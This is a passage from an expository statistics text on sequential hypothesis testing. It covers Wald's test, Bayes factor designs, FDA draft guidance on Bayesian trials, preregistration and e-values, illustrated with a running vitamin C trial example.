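The vitamin C investigator can interpret a Bayes factor of 3.06 without a plan. But the funder will want to know how many pairs the trial may need and how likely it is to give a conclusive result, and a sceptical reader will want to know that the investigator didn't pick the prior or the outcome after seeing the results. So the investigator should decide beforehand how much evidence to require for each hypothesis, when and how often to check the data, and when to stop if the evidence is still inconclusive.

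### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the first general method for sequential testing, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in the 1940s. It compares two simple hypotheses. The researcher updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops in favor of H1 when it reaches an upper threshold A, or in favor of H0 when it falls to a lower threshold B. For simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is the Bayes factor, but Wald chose his thresholds to control error rates.

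The researcher first picks α, the type I error rate, and β, the probability of accepting H0 when H1 is true. The *power* of the test is 1 − β. Wald's thresholds are

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

By the argument used for calibration, the Bayes factor is at least A times as likely to end at or above A under H1 as under H0. Those probabilities are 1 − β and α, respectively, so A can be no more than (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning at the lower end gives B. The thresholds are approximate because the last observation usually moves the Bayes factor slightly past them.

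Suppose the investigator tests θ = 0.5 (H0) against θ = 0.7 (H1) with α = 5% and β = 10%. The trial stops for H1 at a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.05 = 18 and for H0 at 0.1/0.95 = 0.105. After 13 preferences for vitamin C and 4 for the placebo, the Bayes factor is 10.3, so the trial continues. Two more preferences for vitamin C would raise it to 20.2 and stop the trial. Overshooting the threshold like this does little harm to the error rates, since the type I rate still can't exceed 1/18, or 5.6%, and the two rates together can't exceed 15%.

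Wald also showed how to estimate the average length of the trial. If θ is 0.7, each pair adds 0.082 on average to the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor. That logarithm ends at 2.89 in 90% of trials and at −2.25 in the other 10%, an average of 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.082 gives an average length of 29 pairs. If θ is 0.5, the average is 23. A conventional one-sided test with the same error rates needs about 50 pairs every time.

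These are averages, and a particular trial can run much longer. The error rates apply only if θ is exactly 0.5 or 0.7. If θ is about 0.6, both hypotheses are wrong, but the test still accepts H1 a little over 40% of the time.

### Replacing the single alternative with a prior

Few researchers can name a single value for the effect they are looking for. In a *sequential Bayes factor design*, the researcher gives H1 a prior over many effect sizes and collects data until the Bayes factor reaches a preset threshold. Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential hypothesis testing with Bayes factors*, studied this design for comparisons between two group averages. The design typically needed samples 50% to 70% smaller than those of an optimally planned significance test, with the same or a lower long-term rate of wrong conclusions. It also didn't require a correct guess about the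 effect size beforehand.

Much of that saving probably comes from stopping early rather than from the prior. Wald's test, which has no prior over effect sizes, saves 42% of the pairs in the vitamin C example if θ is 0.7 and 54% if it is 0.5. Stefan, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency in sequential testing*, compared the two methods and found that they have much in common despite their different philosophical roots. Which one is more efficient depends on how the researcher specifies the hypotheses and on the true effect.

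In the vitamin C example, if the preferences split evenly, a test of θ = 0.5 against θ = 0.7 reaches 10 to 1 in favour of H0 after 28 pairs. With a uniform prior on θ under H1, it takes 156 pairs, because that prior includes values very close to 0.5, which an even split can hardly rule out. But if θ is really 0.55, the test against 0.7 will drift towards H0, since 0.55 is closer to 0.5, while the test with the uniform prior will eventually favour H1. Specifying a single alternative therefore shortens the trial, at the risk that the alternative is wrong.

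### From Bayes factors to z-values

To choose thresholds, the researcher needs to know how often a design would end with the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer. Until recently, researchers usually estimated this by simulating thousands of studies. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, by Samuel Pawel and Leonhard Held, replaces the simulation with a calculation in terms of z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

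It starts by turning each Bayes factor threshold into a value of z. If H0 says the effect is zero, H1 says it is μ, and the estimate has standard error σ, then

$$BF_{10} = \exp\!\left(\frac{z\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad z_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\mu}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\ln k$$

where z_crit is the z at which BF10 equals k. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so each look has its own critical values. Other priors have other formulas, and where none exists a computer can find the value numerically.

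Pawel and Held apply this to the Low-PV trial, which tested whether the drug ropeginterferon alfa-2b could keep patients with a blood disorder, polycythaemia vera, within a safe range of red blood cell volume. The investigators planned analyses after 50, 100 and 150 patients. They assumed that 50% of the control group and 75% of the treated group would respond, which is an odds ratio of 3. On the log scale μ is then 1.10, and with thresholds of 10 and 1/10 the formula gives these boundaries:

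| Patients per group | Stop for H1 if z is at least | Stop for H0 if z is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.18 | −0.38 |
| 50 | 2.18 | 0.37 |
| 75 | 2.30 | 0.82 |

If the drug works as assumed, z at the first look has a mean of 1.80 and a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of stopping for H1 is 35% and the chance of wrongly stopping for H0 is 1.5%. The study stops for H1 at the second look if z was between the boundaries at the first look and then reaches 2.18. The two z-values share data, so they are correlated, with a correlation of √(25/50), or 0.71. Standard software can use the multivariate normal distribution to compute the probability of each combination of results at the two looks. Adding up these probabilities gives the performance of the whole design.

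With 75 patients per group, the probability of reaching the correct threshold is between 80% and 90% whichever hypothesis is true. Raising it to 90% requires a maximum sample size of 87 patients per group if H0 is true and 102 if H1 is true, so a cautious planner would choose 102.

In the actual trial, 84% of the treated patients and 60% of the controls had responded by the second analysis. That gives a z of 2.60 and a BF10 of 27.9, up from 9.2 at the first analysis. With a threshold of 10, the trial would have ended at the second analysis. The investigators did end it then, using conventional group sequential boundaries.

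Pawel and Held's results closely match simulation. They reanalysed a psychological design with 61 looks, one after every additional pair of participants from 40 to 100 per group, which stops when BF10 reaches 30 or 1/6. For true effects of around half a standard deviation, they calculate a 70.3% chance of stopping for H1 and a 1.8% chance of stopping for H0. The original simulation found 70.6% and 1.6%. The calculation took a few seconds and the simulation about 20 minutes. The method assumes that z is roughly normal, which is a poor approximation for small samples of yes-or-no data. For a trial as small as the vitamin C one, counting the outcomes directly is better.

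A planner can also use one distribution of effects, the *analysis prior*, to compute the Bayes factor and another, the *design prior*, to work out how the study would perform. Putting all of the design prior's probability on an effect of zero gives the type I error rate, so a Bayesian can report that rate if asked.

### Low thresholds and early looks

Pawel and Held simulate one study in which H1 is true. The Bayes factor stays around 1 at first. After about 20 observations it passes 3 in favour of H0, so a researcher who checked then with a threshold of 3 would have stopped with the wrong answer. After about 50 observations it quickly reverses, passing 3 and then 10 in favour of H1.

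The Bayes factor at 20 observations was calculated correctly, but a conclusion drawn at odds of 3 to 1 should be wrong about a quarter of the time if the hypotheses began with even odds. A researcher who finds that unacceptable needs a higher threshold, which can require a larger sample. In the test of a normal mean with a standard normal prior, evidence for H0 can't exceed √(n + 1) to 1, which is 4.6 after 20 observations. With a threshold of 10, the study can't stop for H0 before 99 observations.

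Early stops for H1 are a problem too. *Early stopping in clinical PET studies* examines brain-scanning experiments, where each extra participant is expensive and receives a dose of radiation. In its simulations, the researcher first tests at 12 participants per group, then again after each new patient and control. With a threshold of 4 and a maximum above 30 per group, the false positive rate cannot be kept below 5%. This is consistent with the 1/k limit, which only caps the rate at 25% for that threshold. The paper's remedies are to start later, test less often, widen the prior on the effect size or raise the threshold.

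Widening the prior is the least attractive of these options because it changes the hypothesis to fix a problem with the schedule. A minimum sample size is usually easier to justify, since checking after only a handful of observations saves little and gives a result that depends heavily on the prior.

More looks at the data reduce the average sample size. In designs like the Low-PV trial's, they also raise the chance of a correct conclusion when the maximum sample is small. When the maximum is above about 110 patients per group, they lower that chance, because the trial has more opportunities to stop for the wrong hypothesis. The chance of this error stayed below 5% in every design Pawel and Held examined, but bringing it below 2.5% with many looks required a much larger maximum sample. They conclude that even two or three analyses can greatly improve on a single one.

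### When neither threshold is reached

A study with a maximum sample size can end before the Bayes factor reaches either threshold. Conventional sequential tests usually end by rejecting or accepting H0, but *Informed Bayesian survival analysis* notes that a sequence of Bayes factors may not produce decisive evidence for either hypothesis. The planner should calculate how likely this outcome is.

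Suppose the vitamin C investigator keeps the uniform prior and plans to look after 20 pairs and again after 40. The trial stops for H1 if BF10 is at least 10, which takes a split of 16 to 4 at the first look or 29 to 11 at the second. The investigator sets a lower bar for H0, 1/4, because 40 pairs can't provide evidence of 10 to 1 for no effect. Even this bar is out of reach at 20 pairs, and at 40 it requires a split no more uneven than 22 to 18. Counting the possible outcomes gives:

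| True θ | BF10 at least 10 | BF10 at most 1/4 | Neither | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 57% | 41% | 39.8 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 29% | 61% | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 0.5% | 25% | 31.7 |

The plan is good at finding a large effect and rarely finds one that doesn't exist, but it is poor at almost everything else. If vitamin C helps in 60% of pairs, the trial is about three times as likely to favour H0 as to find the effect, and it usually reaches neither threshold. An investigator who cares about an effect that small needs a larger maximum number of pairs, or at least a stricter threshold for H0, and can see this from the table before running the trial.

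If the trial ends between the thresholds, the investigator should report the Bayes factor as it stands. A BF10 of 3.06 is still some evidence for an effect, even though it falls short of 10, and someone else can continue from where the trial stopped. Calling the result "no effect" would be wrong, and so would quietly lowering the threshold to 3.

Using fewer participants can make a study less likely to reach a conclusion, so a small average sample size is not very informative without the design's power. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, computed stopping rules that balance the value of a correct decision against the cost of continuing. Their optimal design used an average of 14 to 26 patients per arm, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but its power was substantially lower. They think it suits rare diseases and children's medicine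 best, where using fewer patients matters most.

### Estimates after early stopping

Like a conventional group sequential trial, a sequential Bayes factor study that stops early for a large effect tends to exaggerate it. In the two-look plan, a trial stops at the first look in favor of vitamin C only if vitamin C does better in at least 16 of 20 pairs, so every such trial has an estimate of 0.80 or more. If the true θ is 0.6, these estimates average 0.82.

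The Low-PV trial's estimates at least fit the pattern. The odds ratio was 5.1 at the first analysis and 3.5 at the second.

Trials that continue underestimate θ on average. If θ is 0.75, trials that stop after 20 pairs have an average estimate of 0.84, and those that go on to 40 have an average of 0.72. Pooling the pairs from all the trials gives exactly 0.75 on average. The exaggeration therefore comes from looking only at the trials that stopped early, and a meta-analyst who has every trial shouldn't exclude them.

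Bayesians reply that bias is an average over all the data a given θ might produce, whereas a reader has one set of data and doesn't know θ. After a split of 16 to 4, the posterior under H1 has a mean of 17/22, or 0.77, whatever the stopping rule. If the true values of θ for different remedies were drawn from the uniform prior, they would average 0.77 among all remedies that produced this split, including those whose trials stopped because of it. A reader who gave H0 even odds at the start would now give it a 9% probability, and averaging over both hypotheses lowers the estimate to 0.75.

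This reply is correct, but it depends on the prior, as calibration does. If most cold remedies that work have θ near 0.6, 0.77 is still much too high. A prior concentrated around 1/2, such as beta(5, 5), gives 0.70. An investigator who reports an effect size from a trial that stopped early should therefore have a better reason for choosing a prior than that it makes the arithmetic easy. The raw proportion, 0.80, is the worst of these estimates.

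### What the FDA asks for

A regulator may have to approve the plan for a trial of a new medicine. In the United States, the relevant document is the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It mostly discusses posterior probabilities instead of Bayes factors. A typical success criterion requires the posterior probability of an effect larger than *a* to exceed *c*, and the guidance describes three ways to choose *a* and *c*.

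One way to choose c is to keep the type I error rate at a set level, typically 2.5% in a one-sided test. The FDA considers this suitable when a sponsor uses Bayesian methods to run a complicated adaptive trial rather than to bring in outside evidence, and potentially useful when the prior expresses a lack of information. If the trial has interim analyses, the sponsor must specify a criterion for each, and the criteria together must keep the overall error rate at that level.

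Another approach is to take the posterior probability at face value. If the probability that a drug works is 0.98, we decide whether the 0.02 probability that it doesn't is low enough for the disease being treated. This requires a prior that accurately summarises what was known before the trial. The third approach is to set the threshold by weighing benefits against risks, which can include the consequences of approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one.

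Sponsors can go without type I error control only if the FDA agrees. They must then show how the design performs under a range of plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. Performance measures include *Bayesian power* (the chance that the trial succeeds, averaged over a prior) and the proportion of successful trials in which the drug worked.

Error control is especially important when the prior is vague. With a flat prior, a posterior probability above 0.975 that a drug is better than placebo is equivalent to a z above 1.96, so applying this criterion at five equally spaced looks raises the one-sided type I error rate from 2.5% to about 7%. The 1/k limit doesn't help because it applies only to a simple H0, and "the drug is no better than placebo" includes every harmful effect as well as zero. The draft allows sponsors to use a sceptical prior instead of a stricter criterion, since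 such a prior counteracts lucky early results.

*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes the biostatistician Frank Harrell's objection to combining Bayesian decisions with frequentist error limits. He argues that the combination causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that this drug works, not a long-run error rate. Harrell is right about what a doctor needs. But a regulator also has to deal with companies that choose their own priors and profit from approval, and the type I error rate lets the regulator check the design without relying on the company's prior.

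The guidance is still a draft and isn't binding. The Federal Register (2026) announced it on January 12 and invited comments until March 13. *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), from the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called it a draft on June 5. The FDA does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026.

### What to preregister and report

A reader can audit a sequential study only if its plan was on record before the data. The plan should state:

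1. The primary outcome, how the investigators will measure it, and which participants or observations they will exclude.
2. Both hypotheses and every prior, with numbers in them.
3. The threshold for each hypothesis, the sample size at the first look, the spacing of later looks and the maximum.
4. How often the design would favour H1, favour H0 or reach neither threshold, for no effect and for several plausible effects.
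5. What the investigators will conclude if they reach neither threshold, and what else might end the study.

The report should give the Bayes factor at every look, the reason for stopping, any departure from the plan, and the final result under several priors. Where privacy allows, the investigators should also publish the data in the order they collected them. Some laboratories upload their data automatically during collection, which makes it harder to leave anything out.

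If the data are complete and the actual reason for stopping was noninformative, a departure from the stopping rule is the least serious problem an audit could find. Missing data are much worse. Suppose one laboratory publishes a trial with a 16 to 4 split and a BF10 of 10.3, while another tests 20 pairs, finds an even split and never publishes it. Together they have 26 preferences for vitamin C and 14 for the placebo, which gives a BF10 of 1.16. The first laboratory did nothing wrong, and no calculation on its data could have revealed the problem. A registry would at least show that the second trial existed.

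Switching outcomes causes a similar problem within a single study. Suppose the investigator records ten unrelated outcomes in 20 pairs, finds a 16 to 4 split on one and even splits on the other nine, and reports only the first. If that outcome was primary from the start, its Bayes factor is 10.3. If the investigator expected vitamin C to affect only one of the ten but didn't know which, the correct Bayes factor is the average over all ten. The nine even splits each have a BF10 of 0.27, so the average is 1.27. To tell which Bayes factor applies, readers need a record, made before the trial began, of what the investigator named as the primary outcome.

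## Controlling false positives without fixing the sample size

Even a preregistered study can depart from its plan. A monitoring committee may call an extra meeting because of a promising trend, a funder may pay for more patients, or another laboratory may repeat the experiment because the first result looked interesting. Group sequential tests lose their error guarantee when the results prompt such changes. Rejecting H0 once BF10 reaches 20 still keeps the type I error rate at or below 5%, but this is guaranteed only if H0 is simple. *E-values* extend the guarantee to composite null hypotheses.

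An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in H0. Large values count against H0. By Markov's inequality, rejecting H0 when the e-value is at least 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, and raising the threshold to 40 lowers that limit to 2.5%.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

*Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) explains the definition of an e-value, E, with a ticket that costs $1 and pays E dollars once the data are in. If H0 is true, the ticket pays at most $1 on average. If it pays $20, either the buyer was lucky or H0 is false.

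Suppose a bettor starts with 1 unit and, for each pair in the vitamin C trial, stakes 40% of the current total on vitamin C. Each bet multiplies the total by 1.4 if vitamin C does better and by 0.6 if the placebo does. These bets are fair if θ = 0.5. After 13 preferences for vitamin C and 4 for the placebo, the bettor has 1.4¹³ × 0.6⁴ = 10.3 units. This is also the likelihood ratio for θ = 0.7 against θ = 0.5, so choosing a stake is equivalent to choosing an alternative hypothesis.

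The Bayes factor with a uniform prior corresponds to a more cautious strategy. After s preferences for vitamin C and f for the placebo, the bettor stakes a fraction |s − f|/(s + f + 2) of their current money on whichever is ahead, so the first stake is zero. At 13 to 4, the bettor has 3.06 units and stakes 9/19 of them on vitamin C. Any Bayes factor against a simple H0 is an e-value, because its expected value under H0 is 1.

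To maximise expected winnings, a bettor would stake everything each time. If θ were 0.7, the expected total would grow by 40% per pair, but the bettor would have only a 0.2% chance of having any money left after 17 pairs. Grünwald and colleagues instead maximise the expected logarithm of the e-value under H1, because the average logarithm determines how fast money grows when returns multiply. For θ = 0.7, the best stake by this standard is 40% of the bettor's current money, and the bettor reaches 20 units after roughly 36 pairs.

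### When H0 is composite

Suppose the investigator wants to know whether vitamin C is better than the placebo, so that H0 is θ ≤ 1/2 and H1 is θ > 1/2. A uniform prior on each side is a natural choice. Under H1, vitamin C then has a 75% chance of doing better in the first pair, and under H0 it has a 25% chance. After that pair, BF10 is 3 if vitamin C does better and 1/3 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 3θ + (1 − θ)/3.

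| True θ | Expected BF10, uniform prior on H0 | Expected BF10, all of H0's prior at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

With the uniform prior on H0, the Bayes factor's expected value averages exactly 1 over that prior, but it is 1.67 if vitamin C does nothing, so this Bayes factor is not an e-value. Checking the data repeatedly makes the problem much worse. In a large sample, the Bayes factor passes 20 whenever vitamin C is ahead by about 1.67 standard errors. If θ is exactly 1/2, an investigator who never stops testing is certain to see it pass 20.

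Grünwald and colleagues solve this by keeping the prior on H1 and changing the one on H0. They choose the prior that brings the predictions of H0 as close as possible to those of H1, measured by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

$$D = \sum_x P(x \mid H_1)\,\ln\frac{P(x \mid H_1)}{P(x \mid H_0)}$$

Minimising the average log Bayes factor that a researcher would get if H1 were true makes the expected evidence against H0 as weak as possible. The result is called the *reverse information projection* of H1 onto H0, and the Bayes factor it produces has been proved to be an e-value.

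In the example, priors on θ under H0 can give vitamin C any chance from 0 to 50% of doing better in the first pair. The closest to the 75% chance under H1 is 50%, which requires putting all the prior weight on θ = 1/2. BF10 is then 1.5 if vitamin C does better and 0.5 if it doesn't. Its expected value is θ + 0.5, which never exceeds 1 under H0 because θ is at most 1/2.

For the full 13 to 4 result, the uniform prior on H0 gives a BF10 of about 64, while the projection gives 6.0. Much of the 64 comes from harmful values of θ, which fit the data very poorly. Someone who thought those values plausible beforehand should still multiply their odds by 64, but a researcher who has promised a 5% error rate has to use 6.0.

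Grünwald and colleagues admit that letting the prior on H1 determine the prior on H0 may feel "un-Bayesian". Finding the projection is also quite challenging for most members of a large class of standard models, according to *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024). *Reverse information projections and optimal e-statistics* (2024) extends the method to some cases where the divergence is infinite for every prior on H0.

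Some problems don't need a projection. The usual Bayesian t test already gives an e-value because of its special prior on the unknown variance. *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) describes a simple bet for trials that compare response rates. The bettor matches each treated patient with a control and stakes a fraction λ of the money on the treated patient doing better. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the treated patient responds, by 1 − λ if only the control does, and otherwise stays the same. Under H0 the two groups have the same response rate, so a win and a loss are equally probable whatever that rate is, and the bet is fair.

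### Why a list of e-values is not enough

Suppose the investigator computes a separate e-value for each pair, which is 2 if vitamin C does better and 0 if the placebo does. If θ is 1/2, each e-value has an expected value of 1. But an investigator who stops at the first pair in which vitamin C does better and reports that pair's e-value will always report 2.

To be free to stop at any time, the researcher needs an *e-process*, a sequence of statistics whose expected value under H0 is at most 1 at every stopping time. Multiplying the returns from successive bets produces one if each bet is fair or unfavourable given the earlier results. In the example, the product doubles with each preference for vitamin C but falls to zero permanently at the first preference for the placebo. By Ville's inequality, an e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if H0 is true.

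The distinction matters for methods that recalculate everything at each look. Mulder (2024), in *Comment on "Safe Testing" by Grünwald, de Heide, and Koolen*, simulated fractional Bayes factors for a t test with 20 observations and found that their expected value under H0 stayed within the limit. This supports using them at a fixed sample size but doesn't justify optional stopping, because fractional Bayes factors don't satisfy the chain rule.

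Reverse information projection has the same limitation. Chugg and colleagues point out that redoing the projection at each sample size does not generally produce an e-process. It does produce one for the directional vitamin C test, because H1 always gives vitamin C at least a 50% chance of doing better in the next pair. The investigator therefore always bets on vitamin C, and those bets can't be favourable if θ is at most 1/2.

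### The anytime-valid p-value

A researcher whose journal insists on p-values can convert an e-process into one:

$$p_n = \frac{1}{\max(E_1,\dots,E_n)}$$

If H0 is true, the chance that this *anytime-valid* p-value ever falls to α or below is at most α. For the vitamin C trial, this p-value is 0.33 if 3.06 is the highest Bayes factor so far, while the ordinary test with the sample size fixed at 17 pairs gives 0.049.

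The anytime-valid p-value never rises, because it uses the maximum Bayes factor so far. With five successes followed by five failures, it falls to 0.19 after the fifth success and stays there, even though the Bayes factor ends at 0.37, in favour of H0.

Sokolova and Sokolov's reanalysis of a 1965 trial of ulcer surgery shows how much the order of the patients can affect the p-value. Seven of 100 patients died after treatment A, and one of 100 after each of treatments B and C. The order of the patients was not available, so they simulated one. The e-process peaked at 15.3 for A against B and 45.8 for A against C, which gives p-values of 0.065 and 0.022, on opposite sides of their 0.025 threshold. Both e-processes finished at about 12.5. The peaks differed only because, in the simulated order, the death on treatment C came after all seven on treatment A. A report should therefore give the final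 value of the e-process as well as the p-value.

E-values also allow some freedom to choose the error rate after seeing the data. An investigator who planned to reject at 5% and ends with an e-value of 100 can report a rejection at 1%. Suppose a false rejection at level α carries a loss of 1/α, so that stronger claims carry larger losses when they are wrong. If H0 is true, the expected loss is at most 1 even when the data influence the choice of α, a guarantee that ordinary p-values don't provide.

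### From one study to the next

Suppose a study gives an e-value of 3, and another team, encouraged by this, runs a second study and gets 7. The product, 21, is still an e-value because, if H0 is true, the second study's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, whatever the first study found. If nobody runs the second study, the e-value stays at 3. Grünwald and colleagues call this practice *optional continuation* and compare it to gambling in a casino where no rule for staying or leaving makes the games profitable.

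The second team must choose its bet before seeing its own results, and both studies must test the same null hypothesis. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that the hypothesis is rarely identical across trials, because populations and outcome measures change.

A replication Bayes factor starts from the posterior of the original study, but an e-value doesn't have to. Restarting the vitamin C calculation with the uniform prior gave a product of 1.58, which is the wrong Bayes factor for a single shared θ. It is still a valid e-value because each batch was a fair bet under H0, even though the second bet was a poor one that ignored what the first batch had shown. A meta-analyst who multiplies published Bayes factors against a simple H0 will therefore get the wrong posterior odds but won't raise the type I error rate.

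P-values must first be converted into e-values. Taking 1/p doesn't work because, as Mulder notes, its expected value under H0 is infinite. One valid conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.049 into only 2.3 and reaches 20 only when p falls to about 0.0006. Chugg and colleagues find such conversions weak compared with e-values designed for the problem.

Multiplying e-values also fails when they share data, but their average is still an e-value however they depend on one another. In the outcome-switching example, the average of 1.27 over ten outcomes is therefore a valid e-value even if the outcomes are correlated.

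### The cost in power

A guarantee that covers every possible stopping rule will be conservative for any particular one. With 17 pairs and a uniform prior, BF10 reaches 20 only if the split is at least as lopsided as 15 to 2, whereas the ordinary test rejects H0 at 13 to 4. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure had a false positive rate of 2.2%, below the 5% allowed.

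Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with up to 200 patients per group and 20 equally spaced looks at the data. The response rate was 30% in the control group and, if the drug worked, 45% in the treated group. They aimed for a one-sided type I error rate of 2.5%.

| Monitoring rule | Type I error rate | Power | Average patients per group if the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted p-value | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |
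| Posterior probability above 0.975 | 13.5% | 93.2% | 76 |
| Group sequential, O'Brien-Fleming type | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| E-value | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Posterior probability above about 0.998 | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |

The first two rules fail to control the false positive rate. The e-value rule has 14 percentage points less power than the group sequential rule and barely reduces the number of patients enrolled. It does slightly better than the Bayesian rule, but that rule uses the same posterior threshold at every look, so its performance reflects that design more than Bayesian monitoring in general.

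The gap depends on the size of the effect. With five looks, it was 2 percentage points when the drug raised the response rate from 10% to 30%, but 28 points when it raised the rate from 30% to 40%. The e-value rule's power also depends on the stake, λ. It was 72% with the best λ, about 0.31, but 12% with a λ of 0.10. The best λ depends on the effect size, so a bad guess about the effect wastes patients, as it does in a conventional power calculation.

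Sokolova and Sokolov also report that with a look after every patient pair, power falls to 10% for the group sequential rule and rises to 75% for the e-value rule. That comparison is unreliable. The group sequential rule had a type I error rate of 4.3% in those simulations, and in theory its power should not fall that far, because continuous O'Brien-Fleming monitoring needs a final z of about 2.24, barely above the 2.15 they used for 20 looks. The likely cause is that the normal approximation is inaccurate with only a few patients. A trial with a reliable schedule should probably use a group sequential test. The case for e-values is strongest when nobody knows how often the investigators will look or whether they will extend the trial.

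### The link with adaptive designs

Adaptive designs, available for more than 30 years, are another way to change a clinical trial partway through. In an *adaptive design*, the investigators use the first-stage results to choose the sample size, or even the test, for the second stage. Beforehand, they specify a *conditional error function*, which converts the first-stage data into an error rate for the second stage. This error rate must average at most α if H0 is true.

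In June 2026, Brannath and Fischer proved in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that these designs are formally equivalent to tests that multiply successive e-values. Dividing the conditional error rate by α gives an e-value for the first stage. Conversely, multiplying the current e-value by α gives the error rate available for the rest of the study.

The vitamin C investigator has a Bayes factor of 3.06 against θ = 1/2 and an α of 5%, so new data can be tested at a significance level of 0.05 × 3.06 = 15.3%. The investigator could decide now to test 20 new pairs, analyse them once with an ordinary test, and reject H0 if their p-value is at most 0.153. The overall type I error rate would still be at most 5%, even though nobody had planned a second stage.

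In betting terms, that final test stakes all the investigator's money and returns either 20 units or nothing, so a failed test ends the study. Brannath and Fischer explain that adaptive designs are meant to use the whole permitted error rate, whereas e-value tests usually leave some money unbet in case someone wants to continue. A test can't do both. They also show that an adaptive design can often improve on an e-value test when the distribution of the data under H0 is known, which suggests that some of the lost power can be recovered.

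### Four measures of evidence

Chugg and colleagues compare p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values on 21 criteria from different schools of statistics. The table gives their verdicts on the criteria that concern sampling plans. "With error control" means the measure also limits the type I error rate.

| Can the measure handle this? | Ordinary p-value | Likelihood ratio, simple hypotheses | Bayes factor, priors fixed in advance | E-value |
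|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a study because of the data | No | Yes, with error control | Yes | Only as an e-process, with error control |
| Adding a study because of earlier results | No | Yes, with error control | Yes | Yes, with error control |
| Further studies that nobody ran | No | Yes, with error control | Yes | Yes, with error control |
| Unused parts of one study's protocol | No | Yes, with error control | Yes | Partly, for some e-processes |
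| Equal evidence from proportional likelihoods | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, for some e-processes |

Chugg and colleagues give the example of a trial of 50 patients. The researchers tell their boss that the result is promising, and he agrees to pay for 30 more patients, but he cancels the extension when he hears that the p-value is 0.1. Chugg and colleagues argue that the p-value is now invalid, even though the trial had the planned 50 patients, because the boss would have let it continue if the data had been different. This conclusion goes too far if the rule for continuing is on record, because adaptive designs can provide an overall p-value that equals the first-stage p-value when the trial stops there. The argument is much stronger if the boss decides on a whim.

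An old example from the statistician John Pratt shows how unused parts of a protocol can affect a p-value. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes with a meter that can't read above 10. None of the readings reaches 10, but the limit still changes the p-value. The p-value changes back if she had a second meter ready for higher voltages, and changes again if that meter turns out to have been broken. The likelihood ratio is the same in all three cases. Nobody yet knows how far this is also true of e-processes beyond comparisons of two simple hypotheses.

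E-values generally violate the likelihood principle as Berger and Wolpert state it, but they satisfy a looser version. Multiplying the density of any distribution p in H0 by the e-value and rescaling the result to a total of 1 gives another distribution, q. The e-value is never larger than the likelihood ratio q/p. No similar relation holds for p-values.

The table favors e-values, since some of its entries credit them with properties that only certain e-values have. Two of the three authors, Ramdas and Grünwald, also helped develop the theory. But they say that the list is not a scorecard, and they concede that the amount of evidence depends on how the analyst bets. The same 17 pairs have given e-values of 3.06, 6.0 and 10.3. Bayes factors vary with the prior in the same way. Statisticians agree even less about what makes a bet optimal than about what makes a test powerful.

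### What does a large e-value support?

Chugg and colleagues also concede that a large e-value need not support any particular alternative. If the file compressor zip can shorten 1,000 supposedly random bits to 980, the e-value against randomness is 2²⁰, or about a million. The corresponding q is a complicated distribution that follows from how zip works, and nobody believes it generated the bits. A small e-value can be equally uninformative, because a bettor who stakes nothing always has an e-value of 1, no matter how far H0 is from the truth.

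Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, turn this into a Bayesian objection. They distinguish what a number represents, whether its error guarantee holds, and where to set the decision threshold. A valid e-process need not be a likelihood ratio between hypotheses that anyone holds, and it can have no power. A threshold of 20 limits false positives, but for a Bayesian the best threshold depends on the prior odds and how bad each type of error would be. With even prior odds and a false positive four times as bad as a false negative, the best threshold would be 4.

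In the chiropractic example, five successes are followed by five failures, and restarting with the uniform prior between the batches gives a product of 28.4. This is a valid e-value, and it justifiably rejects H0 at the 5% level, since a fair coin would make both batches unanimous with probability only 1/256. However, the product supports an alternative in which θ changes between the batches, so it is not evidence that the treatment works.

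Evidence against H0 can be useful even if it supports no particular alternative, for instance when checking a random number generator without a theory of how it might fail. A clinical researcher usually has an alternative in mind, and should bet on it and state it in the report. The e-value of 6.0 for vitamin C comes from spreading the bet evenly over values of θ between 0.5 and 1, so a reader can see which alternative it supports and decide whether that alternative is plausible.
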